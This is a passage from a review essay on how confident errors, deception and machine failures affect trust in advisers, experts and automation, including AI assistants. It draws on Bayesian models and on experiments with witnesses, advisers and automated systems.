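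The hot stove effect also depends on people being able to stop using a source. A patient with only one local hospital will keep learning about its doctors, and someone whose search engine displays AI answers above the results will keep seeing them. People who have stopped using a source may also hear about it from those who still do. The effect should therefore be strongest for new sources that are easy to replace and that people use in private.

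### Judging a source by what one already believes

On many public questions, such as whether a policy caused a recession, listeners never learn for certain who was right, so they have to judge a source partly by whether it agrees with them. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that a vaccine is safe. She also thinks an expert is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or just guessing. The expert then says the vaccine is safe. Given her beliefs, a reliable expert would say this with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and a guesser would say it with probability 0.5. She should therefore multiply her odds that the expert is reliable by 0.42/0.5, or 0.84.

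Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, argue that people carry this too far. In their model, people assess an expert's credibility using beliefs that the same evidence has already changed, so they count the evidence twice. In the vaccine example, a simple form of the mistake would be to multiply the odds by 0.84 twice, lowering them to 0.71. The model predicts that first impressions of an expert's credibility will cause lasting disagreement, and that people who meet the same experts in a different order will end up disagreeing. It also predicts that too little trust will be hard to undo. An expert whose first well-known statement was unwelcome may therefore get little credit for later ones that are correct.

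Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how a small political bias can have a large effect on trust. People in their model follow the news on a long series of topics and never learn the truth about any of them. They compare each source's reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased, and trust the sources that agree with it most. After many topics,

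trust in a source = its accuracy + (listener's bias × source's bias) ÷ listener's accuracy

Accuracy here is the correlation of a source's reports, or of the listener's reasoning, with the truth. Bias is the correlation with the conservative position on each topic, and is negative for a liberal bias. (The formula assumes that neither side's position is closer to the truth on average.)

For example, a conservative whose own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.15 would trust a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 at 0.8. She would place more trust in a right-leaning source with an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, at 0.5 + (0.15 × 0.5)/0.2 = 0.875. A liberal with the opposite bias would trust the same right-leaning source at only 0.125. If the accuracy of their own reasoning were 0.6 instead of 0.2, they would trust the right-leaning source at 0.625 and 0.375 respectively, and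 both would trust the neutral source more.

The bias has such a large effect because the listener knows that her reasoning is poor. If her accuracy is 0.2, her conclusions would correlate only 0.2 with the reports of a perfect source. She therefore treats even slight agreement as strong evidence of accuracy, and a small shared bias is enough to create slight agreement. A listener with no bias would eventually learn every source's true accuracy, however poor her reasoning. But with an accuracy of 0.2, she would need around 100 topics to tell a perfect source from a worthless one with reasonable confidence.

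When people judge a source by their own opinions, a confident error that suits their politics raises their trust in it, and an unwelcome truth lowers it. Gentzkow and colleagues find that following a politically diverse set of sources may not help and can make the disagreement worse. Their result depends on people being unable to observe the truth directly. When outcomes are easy to see, as when a program crashes or a hurricane misses the coast, people can check sources against what happened, so political bias should distort trust much less.

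*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) models people who hear competing sources of uncertain reliability. In the model, people with more precise information of their own are more likely to identify the real expert. Competition between sources may therefore widen the knowledge gap between them and less informed people, who most need an expert but are less likely to recognise one.

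### Whether trust is easier to destroy than to create

According to the psychologist Paul Slovic's *asymmetry principle*, trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic drew on college students' reactions to good and bad news about nuclear power. The bad news affected their reported trust much more. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) recounts that Slovic attributed this to psychological tendencies that later researchers called a negativity bias.

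But a greater response to bad news is not in itself evidence of a psychological bias, because an unbiased listener would also respond more to failures than to successes from any source she expects to be reliable. If a source claims to be right 95% of the time, she learns little from another success and much from a failure. The asymmetry reverses when she expects a source to be usually wrong. Suppose she thinks a stock tipster is right either 30% or 5% of the time. A successful tip raises the odds of the 30% rate sixfold, while a failed one divides them by only 1.36.

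Later surveys confirmed the asymmetry but also found limits to it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. They also examined how far people's prior beliefs accounted for the result. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, found that people's response to news depended on whether it was good or bad and how much they had already trusted the industry. White and Eiser (2005) reported that the size of the asymmetry varied with how specific the news was and how risky the hazard was.

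Bayes' rule also explains why established trust can persist after an error. A listener who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the 95% source is calibrated still has odds of 16.5 to 1 after an error, and her estimate of its accuracy falls only from 94.8% to 93.6%. If she starts with even odds, the same error lowers her estimate by almost nine points. Established hospitals and weather services should therefore lose less trust after an isolated error than a new AI product with the same accuracy. The surveys on nuclear power and food measured stated trust, not reliance.

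### Where real audiences depart from the model

These calculations assume a listener who weighs each outcome correctly, but people in experiments tend to infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. A right answer from a source that claims 95% confidence is weak evidence and an error is strong evidence, so real audiences may forgive errors too easily. If they treated a right answer as multiplying the odds by 1.5 and an error as dividing them by 4, three or four successes would offset an error instead of six.

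The model also treats each source separately, whereas people reasonably generalise from one source to others like it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that two companies' assistants are so alike that either both are calibrated or neither is. One confident error by the first assistant lowers the probability that it is calibrated from 50% to 14%, and the probability for the second from 50% to 32%, although the second has made no error. A rational loss of trust can therefore spread through a whole industry. How far it should spread depends on how alike the sources are, which the public has little means of knowing.

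Another assumption is that the source stays the same. Someone who checks an AI model's answers only occasionally needs six months to find out that it is overconfident, and the developer may replace it before then. Users who start afresh with each version may never collect enough evidence about any of them.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that people remember how sure a source sounded. In the model, confident errors reduce trust more than tentative ones only because the listener compares each outcome with the source's stated confidence. In practice, an audience may remember only whether the source was right or wrong. To such an audience, a source that claims to be 95% sure and one that claims to be 70% sure will seem equally trustworthy if both are right 70% of the time.

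## Experiments with human advisers: confident error and deceit

In experiments, people tend to believe confident advisers until they learn of a mistake. They then often trust a hesitant adviser more, even one who made the same mistake. People who can't check the advice, or would have to pay to check it, follow the confident adviser more closely. Deception damages trust for longer than the same bad conduct without deception. But the main experiments on deceit compared it with selfishness or incompetence, so they are only indirect evidence of how a lie compares with an honest but overconfident mistake.

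### Why people believe confident advisers

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of accuracy. Price and Stone coined the term in 2004. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes Price and Stone's experiment, in which participants saw two advisers' forecasts of whether stocks would go up or down. Both advisers favoured the same direction every time and were right in 18 of 24 cases, but one stated 15 points more confidence, for example 80% where the other said 65%. Participants preferred the more confident adviser, even though they learned whether the forecasts were right.

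The more confident adviser was closer to the outcome on 18 of the 24 occasions, and participants may have noticed little else. They also seem to have had no money at stake, so they had little reason to keep a careful tally. Sah and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the adviser was not overconfident enough for people to notice. Language models and human forecasters have even smaller average confidence gaps, at about 2 to 12 points. The experiments that did find a penalty used much cruder overconfidence, such as advisers who were 95% sure and wrong every time.

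Believing confident people is reasonable if they usually know more. According to the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney, in *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge* (2011), people begin with a *presumption of calibration*, the assumption that an informant's confidence matches their knowledge. Once people have evidence about how well the two match, confidence persuades them only if the informant's confidence has proved justified.

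### Witnesses who make a mistake

Tenney and three colleagues tested the effect of an error in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also mistakenly said that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said he had. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the hesitant one more credible when there was.

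A hesitant prosecution witness who had made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who had made none. But each version had only about 12 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible at first, but they found the hesitant one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. Overconfidence about those earlier activities had damaged the witness's credibility about the accident.

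In a follow-up reported in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that a good excuse can repair most of the damage. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) describes a replication with 108 online participants, compared with 105 in the original. Two witnesses described a car accident. One was confident about everything, while the other was unsure who the passenger had been. Both identified the same man, and both were wrong. Participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver.

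The same researchers ran an experiment with another 109 people, in which both witnesses identified the right man. Participants then learned from camera footage that neither witness could have seen his face. The table gives average credibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the share of participants who believed the confident witness when they had to choose.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Hesitant witness | Chose the confident witness |
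|---|---|---|---|
| Replication: testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Replication: both were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| Replication: the passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| New experiment: testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| New experiment: both were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| New experiment: neither saw his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The error lowered the confident witness's rating by 1.7 points but did not lower the hesitant witness's. News of the twin reversed most of that drop, leaving the confident witness slightly below the starting level, whereas in the 2008 study the rating had recovered fully.

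A confident witness who was right by luck ended with a lower rating (3.43) than one who was wrong for a good reason (4.07). The researchers assigned people to the two experiments at random, so the comparison is fair. Participants evidently cared more about whether the witness had good reason to be confident than about whether he was right. Outside the laboratory, people seldom learn a source's reasons, so they are more likely to be like the participants who knew only that the witness was wrong. Those participants gave the lowest rating in either experiment.

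This way of judging people seems to develop with age. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which children aged five and six considered how confident and how accurate informants were, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

### Confidence as a promise

One explanation for the penalty is that people who rely on bad advice are annoyed with whoever gave it. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue more specifically that confident speakers stake their reputations on their messages, which gives listeners a reason to accept them. If a message proves unreliable, listeners hold the speaker to that commitment by trusting the speaker less.

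In three of their four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser. They were more likely to follow the confident one, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. Annoyance at having followed bad advice could alone account for that result, so the researchers also had participants choose between advisers who differed in competence. Participants followed the more competent adviser and again learned that the advice was bad. Their trust fell further when they had followed an adviser for his confidence than when they had followed one for his competence. They had relied on bad advice in both cases, so reliance alone does not explain the difference.

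On this account, a confident error is a little like a broken promise, because the adviser meant no harm but encouraged people to rely on him more than he should have. The error is then partly a failure of integrity as well as of competence, which may narrow the difference between a confident error and a lie.

### When checking has a price

All these participants learned about the error without having to do anything. Sah and colleagues varied how easy it was to find out. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They could revise each estimate after seeing one from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. More accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure, and was either right every time or wrong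 every time. Participants saw the correct weight after each of these photographs.

Participants rated the adviser's credibility at the end. Advisers who had been right scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were hesitant. Those who had been wrong scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if hesitant. Being wrong lowered the rating by 1.77 points for confident advisers and 0.83 for hesitant ones, so high confidence roughly doubled the drop.

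The researchers also measured reliance as how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's, with a score of 1 meaning that they adopted it. Reliance averaged 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no detectable difference. Participants penalised overconfidence in what they said about the adviser but not in how far they followed the advice. Even after the adviser had missed five times in a row, they moved about halfway towards the adviser's next estimates. This may have been reasonable, since they believed the adviser had seen a better photograph.

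In the second study, with 377 people, one group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, another never found out, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. As before, half of the advisers were always wrong.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Participants | Reliance on confident adviser | Reliance on hesitant adviser | Clear difference? |
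|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| For sale | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |

Participants who received no information adopted the confident adviser's estimates almost completely, whether or not those estimates were good. When the information was free, participants again gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

Participants who had to pay for the information bought it 22% of the time, and less often when the adviser sounded sure. Those with a confident adviser checked an average of 0.63 photographs out of five, compared with 1.58 for those with a hesitant one. Among people who never checked, reliance was 0.83 on confident advisers and 0.42 on hesitant ones. Among people who did check, it was almost identical (0.67 and 0.68), although they may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

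People tend to check confident advisers less, which weakens a prediction from the model of a listener who keeps score. In that model, a source that claims 95% confidence is easier to expose than one that claims 70%, because exposing it takes about 9 checked answers instead of 22. But if people check 13% of the confident source's answers and 32% of the other's, as in this experiment, exposing either source takes about 70 answers in total. These checking rates may not carry over exactly, because the hesitant advisers in the experiment were only 30% sure. Still, a confident source may go undetected for longer than its errors alone would suggest.

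### When overconfidence goes unpunished

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no penalty for overconfidence in three studies. According to the summary in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), people who seemed confident gained status in their group. When the others later received clear information about everyone's performance, the overconfident members did not end up with lower status than members who had judged themselves accurately. An earlier set of six studies, *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), found that overconfidence raised people's status in longer-term groups as well as short-term ones. This is one of the few findings that extend beyond a single sitting. Status is not the same as trust, since people may defer to a domineering colleague and still check his figures.

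Tenney and colleagues suspected that the conflicting results came from how people had expressed their confidence. The witnesses had stated their confidence in words, while people in the status studies had shown it mainly through voice and posture. To compare the two forms of expression, the researchers asked 444 online participants to choose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions in photographs of faces. The partner's score would affect the participant's chance of winning $50.

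Half the participants read statements by two candidates. One candidate was confident he had done excellently in a practice round, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The other half of the participants watched short videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round. One spoke firmly with his arms spread over the neighbouring chairs, while the other looked down and spoke timidly. All the participants rated each candidate from 1 to 6, then rated them again after learning that both had scored below average.

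| How the candidates showed confidence | Confident: before | Confident: after | Cautious: before | Cautious: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 4.39 | 2.80 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| In manner | 4.12 | 2.82 | 3.07 | 2.45 |

Before the news, just over two-thirds of each group chose the confident candidate. Afterwards, 40% still chose him if he had made his claim in words, and 67% if he had shown confidence only in his manner. The researchers got much the same result from 201 people with a different task. In a version with 311 participants and women as the candidates, the effect of the news again depended on how the candidates had expressed their confidence.

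Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to *plausible deniability*. A man who sat with his arms spread made no claim that his score could disprove. Their later experiments support this explanation, since a confident manner also damaged a person's reputation when it clearly referred to a testable claim.

The ratings also suggest that people switched to the cautious candidate at least as much because they credited him for judging himself accurately as because they punished his rival. The confident candidate's rating ended at almost the same level in both conditions, and the difference in how far it fell was of borderline statistical significance. The ratings of the two cautious candidates differed more. The one who had correctly predicted a poor score lost nothing, while the timid one, who had predicted nothing, lost 0.62 points. An overconfident source may therefore keep more of its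 audience if no better-calibrated alternative is available.

AI assistants communicate largely in words, so users can hold them to specific claims. But fluent, well-organised prose may act like a confident posture, making an assistant seem capable without committing it to anything a user could later show to be false. This is a conjecture, because the experiments involved only human candidates.

### Mistakes of competence and breaches of integrity

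The 2004 experiments by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared competence with integrity directly. Participants watched a recorded interview with an applicant for an accounting job and learned that the applicant had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job, either through ignorance of the tax rules or on purpose. The applicant either apologised or denied responsibility.

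An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of dishonesty. This is probably because people expect even a good accountant to make a mistake sometimes, so someone who admits one and promises to do better can still seem competent. They don't expect an honest accountant to falsify a return even once, so admitting to it makes the applicant seem dishonest.

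Later evidence also affected how well each response worked. Applicants who had apologised did better than those who had denied guilt if evidence of guilt emerged, but worse if evidence of innocence emerged. Denial is therefore risky for a source whose conduct investigators can reconstruct, for example from a company's internal messages.

These findings support the view that people forgive incompetence more readily than dishonesty, but the tax error differs from a forecaster's or chatbot's confident error because the applicant had not confidently told the interviewer anything false. The accusation was also about a third party, so participants had not suffered themselves.

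In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), participants played a money game over several rounds, deciding in each round whether to entrust money to a partner. The partner at first behaved selfishly, and in some cases also deceived the participant about what he was going to do. After that, he consistently behaved well.

Participants' trust in a partner who had only been selfish recovered after he behaved well consistently. If he had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even when he apologised, promised to change and then kept behaving well. A promise to change sped up the recovery, but it helped less after deception.

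This is the strongest evidence that deceit does additional harm, because both groups of participants experienced the same selfish acts and only one group was also deceived. It is weaker evidence about honest error, because a partner who keeps the money acts against the participant on purpose and a mistaken adviser does not. If selfishness harms trust more than an honest mistake does, the gap between a lie and a mistake should be wider than the experiment shows. But participants could see what the partner had done and whether he had improved, while someone who has received bad pension advice may wait years for comparable evidence about the adviser. "Never" also means within the rounds of one laboratory game, so the result is weak evidence about trust a year later.

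Some of these findings may not carry over to machines. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had 82 people play a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied responsibility. People were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented the breach as a failure of integrity and denied responsibility.

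Kim and colleagues found that denial was the better response to an accusation of dishonesty. But the accounting applicant faced only an allegation, whereas participants in the robot experiment had experienced the broken promise themselves. The robot result therefore fits the finding that denial backfires when there is evidence of guilt. It also shows that people can react to a machine as if it had acted in bad faith, whether or not machines can have intentions.

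### Whether frequent errors can outweigh rare lies

Together, the experiments make it likely that one exposed lie damages trust more than one exposed confident error, but they do not show how much more. None measured trust after the same adviser made the same false statement with the same confidence, once in good faith and once as a lie.

Confident errors could still do more damage in total because they are much more common. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant ten questions a day. A fifth of its answers are wrong but sound confident, and she discovers one in twenty of these errors. In a year, she receives 3,650 answers, of which 730 are wrong, and discovers about 36 of the errors. If she also catches the company that makes the assistant in one lie, that lie would have to do about 36 times as much damage as the average discovered error to match their combined effect.

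Adding up the damage exaggerates the effect of the errors, though. If she reasons like the listener who keeps score and still thinks the assistant honest, her trust will fall no further than its 80% accuracy justifies, and she will learn almost nothing new from the thirtieth error. An exposed lie can push her trust lower, because it makes her doubt whether the company's other statements were sincere. Lies may therefore cause more of the undeserved loss of trust, even if confident errors cause more of the total loss.

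None of these experiments followed an audience through a year of errors. The witness replication took about seven minutes, Sah and colleagues' participants judged five or ten photographs, and participants in the partner-choice experiments rated the same candidates only twice. Because researchers assigned the adviser's confidence at random, such studies can establish that an error made with high confidence damages trust more than the same error made with doubt, but not whether the effect fades after a week or accumulates. Many of the participants were students or paid online volunteers, who had no history with the adviser and could abandon him without consequence.

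### When people take an error for a lie

The comparison between error and deceit also assumes that the audience can tell them apart. Participants in the witness experiments learned the truth from the experimenters, so they had no reason to suspect that the identical twin was invented. A real source has to offer its own excuse, and its audience knows that it has an interest in being believed. News of the twin raised the confident witness's credibility by 1.4 points on a six-point scale, but a witness who told the same story in his own defence might have gained much less.

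In Sah and colleagues' study, participants rated whether the adviser was competent, reliable and consistent, and whether they liked and trusted him. Their answers were so closely correlated that a single factor explained about 74% of the variation. Participants seem to have formed one general opinion of the adviser, at least over five or ten photographs, rather than separate opinions of his ability and character. An overconfident adviser could therefore lose people's goodwill as well as their respect for his judgement, even if they had no evidence that he was insincere.

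Advisers may also be unable to tell whether their own claims are confident errors or deceit. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people a difficult mental task, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. The prospect of payment made these people more confident in their own performance before they tried to convince anyone, even when the researchers asked for their beliefs privately. If they then exaggerated sincerely, their claims would be confident errors, not deceit. But a listener who learned about the payment could reasonably feel deceived, and would be right that money had influenced the claim.

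Many public experts and AI companies have similar incentives. A consultant earns more if clients believe her forecasts, and she may come to believe them too. When the forecasts fail, clients can see the fee and the false claim but not whether she believed it. They have even more reason to be suspicious if all her errors favour her.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, Barbara Spellman, one of Tenney's co-authors, reports that people who suspect deception become more conservative in their decisions but no more accurate.

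## Experiments on trust in machines that fail

People usually trust a machine less after they see it fail, and regain at least some trust once it works properly again. Experiments since the early 1990s have found this with factory controllers and navigation aids, though results from recent work with AI image classifiers are less clear. People sometimes abandon a machine that is still better than the alternative. When failures are rare, they tend to trust the machine too much and stop checking it. Few of these experiments varied how confident the machine appeared, so they are better evidence about error than about overconfidence.

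### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much and so missing its mistakes, and *disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. Parasuraman and Riley also criticised designers and managers who automate tasks without considering the effect on the people who work with the automated system, since this can promote both misuse and disuse.

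Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See attribute such behaviour partly to trust that exceeds or falls short of what the machine can do. They recommend warranted trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's capability.

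A user's trust can match a system's average capability and still be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Suppose an AI assistant gets 95% of arithmetic questions right but only 65% of legal citations. A user who expects 80% accuracy on both has an overall perception gap of zero if she asks equal numbers of each. But she will rely too heavily on the citations and check the arithmetic more than necessary. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call *functional specificity*, which means trusting particular functions to different degrees instead of trusting the system as a whole. They also describe *temporal specificity*, which is how closely trust follows changes in the machine's capability.

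### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray ran the best-known experiments on how trust changes over time, and published the first in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, choosing between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10. The researchers introduced faults that made a controller depart from the operator's setting by an average of 15% to 35%.

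Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings:

trust now = 0.57 × trust before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before

"Before" means on the previous trial. Performance runs from 0 to 100, and the fault term from 1 for the smallest faults to 4 for the largest. The table shows the effect of the largest fault on trust, calculated from the equation, compared with no fault and with the plant's performance held constant.

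| Trial | One fault, then normal operation | Fault that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| Long run | 0 | −4.1 |

A fault that also lowered the plant's performance would reduce trust further, by about 0.6 points for every ten points of performance lost. Even so, the equation predicts that most of the loss of trust from an isolated fault is immediate, and that trust eventually recovers completely.

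Lee and See report that in practice trust did not fully recover when reliability improved. Their explanation resembles the hot stove effect. An operator who has switched a pump to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it.

Trust also helped predict what operators did. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a model that combined trust with self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. Raeth and Reising point out that the operators in Lee and Moray's original experiments were inexperienced. The operators' ratings also covered repeated laboratory trials rather than years of use.

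In related experiments by Bonnie Muir and Moray, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Operators can compensate for a pump that always delivers 20% too little. Lee and See add that trust falls during a persistent fault only until operators understand it and learn to work around it. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that fails only on recent events should lose less trust than one that makes just as many errors but in no pattern users can see.

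A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is some reassurance against a general collapse of trust, but rival chatbots trained in much the same way may be less independent than the controllers were.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's 1996 experiment. Muir and Moray had found that trust began with faith in the machine and only later depended on its dependability and predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. This result challenges their account of how trust develops, but not the basic finding that faults reduce trust.

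### What people expected and what they could use instead

Many people assume a machine they have never used will be nearly perfect. In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, participants expected this of an automated decision aid and relied on it less after seeing it make errors. They relied on it more when the researchers explained why it might err.

An explanation doesn't make an aid more accurate, so it is useful only if people would otherwise rely on the aid too little. It probably helps because people then expect the aid's errors and are less alarmed by them. Lee and See cite a similar finding by Victor Riley, that people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. The evidence on repairing trust after a failure is less consistent. In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023)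 find no clear pattern in experiments on trust repair by autonomous systems, and attribute this to the lack of a coherent theory.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the effect in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even though it had beaten the human forecaster.

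Correcting excess trust can't by itself explain why people abandon a more accurate algorithm after seeing it err. Suppose an algorithm is right 70% of the time and a human forecaster 60%, and a user at first expects 95% from the algorithm. After enough errors, she should lower her estimate to 70% but still choose the algorithm. If she switches to the human, she has either underestimated the algorithm or held it to a stricter standard. Her loss of trust can look reasonable given what she first expected and still lead her to a less accurate source.

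The alternative to the machine is often the user's own judgement, which people tend to overrate too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which an automated aid copied each participant's own behaviour, and so performed exactly as well, yet participants were more confident in themselves. In another study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who know the streets can easily spot a wrong turn and manage without the aid. Public advice on vaccines or pensions is more like the unfamiliar city, since most people can't see a mistake when it happens and have no good alternative to the experts.

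Researchers have also looked for a level of reliability below which trust suddenly drops. The estimates in Lee and See's review are 60%, 70% and 90%, depending on the system and the task. The 11 language models in the calibration tests averaged 79% accuracy, which is above two of these estimates and below the third, so there is no general threshold to apply to AI assistants.

### When people stop checking

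A machine that works well for a long time creates *complacency*, meaning that people check it too little because everything seems to be in order. In a flight simulation described by Lee and See, participants who monitored a highly reliable automated system while doing several other tasks missed many of its failures. In another study, participants whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of the failures. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with less frequent faults produced the same pattern.

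As people trust a machine more, they check it less and notice fewer of its faults, so their trust can keep growing even though the machine still fails occasionally. People also checked a human adviser's accuracy less often when the adviser was confident.

Checking a machine rarely may still be sensible. If an operator has five things to watch and one of them almost never fails, her time is better spent on the other four, even though she will occasionally miss a failure. Neville Moray made this argument about monitoring in general. A missed fault therefore does not by itself show that somebody trusted the machine too much. One would also have to compare the harm the fault caused with the time it would have taken to check often enough to catch it.

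Personality poorly predicts who will miss a machine's failures. In one experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. Participants became substantially better at noticing later failures after researchers handed the monitoring of an engine display back to them for ten minutes. This suggests that people who sometimes do a task without their AI assistant will be better at catching its errors, though the experiment tested only a simulated cockpit.

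### Alarms that are usually false

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. If the danger is rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time it sounds. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 pairs of approaching aircraft is on course to collide, and that an alarm detects 99% of these pairs but also sounds for 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 pairs, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 1,998 times. The alarm is right about 98% of the pairs, yet 95% of its warnings are false. Designers who don't account for how rare the danger is will set the alarm to sound too readily.

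Laboratory participants respond more slowly to warnings when false alarms occur. But Lee and See also report that participants did not slow down in the same way when they heard a rumour that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was. A source's reputation can apparently outweigh what people have seen of its record, at least for a while.

People in real jobs may cope better than laboratory participants. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied records of the automatic alerts that warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. False alerts were frequent, but they did not lead the controllers to neglect the true ones. Controllers are trained and follow the traffic themselves, which probably lets them judge each alert on its merits instead of deciding once and for all whether to believe the system.

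These results don't contradict each other if people's response to an alarm depends on whether they can check it. A controller can look at the two aircraft, while a laboratory participant with no other information can only believe the alarm or ignore it. A householder who receives a public weather warning is somewhere between the two. The consequences of ignoring a true alarm also differ. A participant loses a few points, whereas a controller may contribute to a collision and so has a strong reason to check every alert.

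### Early and late failures

Older studies suggest that early failures do the most lasting harm to trust. Lee and See report that if a machine is unreliable at first, people trust it less and use it less even after it improves, and that trust holds up better if reliability starts high and then declines.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found the opposite for a single error. They showed 364 people an AI system's classifications of 14 images. Participants imagined they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. The AI either made no error or flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, the end or a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

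Severe errors at the end lowered trust the most. Trust averaged 2.72 after these, compared with 3.35 after mild errors in the same position. In the military setting, a severe error at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no error did. One participant objected that a human would not have made such a mistake, which could have cost lives. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant, but each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

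Someone who judged the system only by its record would trust it equally wherever the error came, because 13 right answers and one wrong answer are the same evidence in any order. She might reasonably give more weight to a recent error if she suspected that the system had changed. But Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, just after the last image. People who saw the error first had since seen 13 correct classifications, while those who saw it last had seen none after it. The pasteurisation experiments found that trust recovers after an isolated fault, so the late error may have seemed worse only because it was recent.

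The participants also had to look at all 14 images, whatever they thought of the classifier, so the hot stove effect could not occur. An early error may therefore do more lasting damage outside the laboratory, where people can stop using a system. In earlier research on robots, one study found that late failures hurt trust more, while another found that severe early failures did.

### When ratings and behaviour separate

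Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, followed 131 people through a longer run of bad advice. Participants first sorted images into two categories by themselves. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others classified geometric shapes by rules they had to work out. In a second session they classified 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the session. In the second third its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, then returned to 90%.

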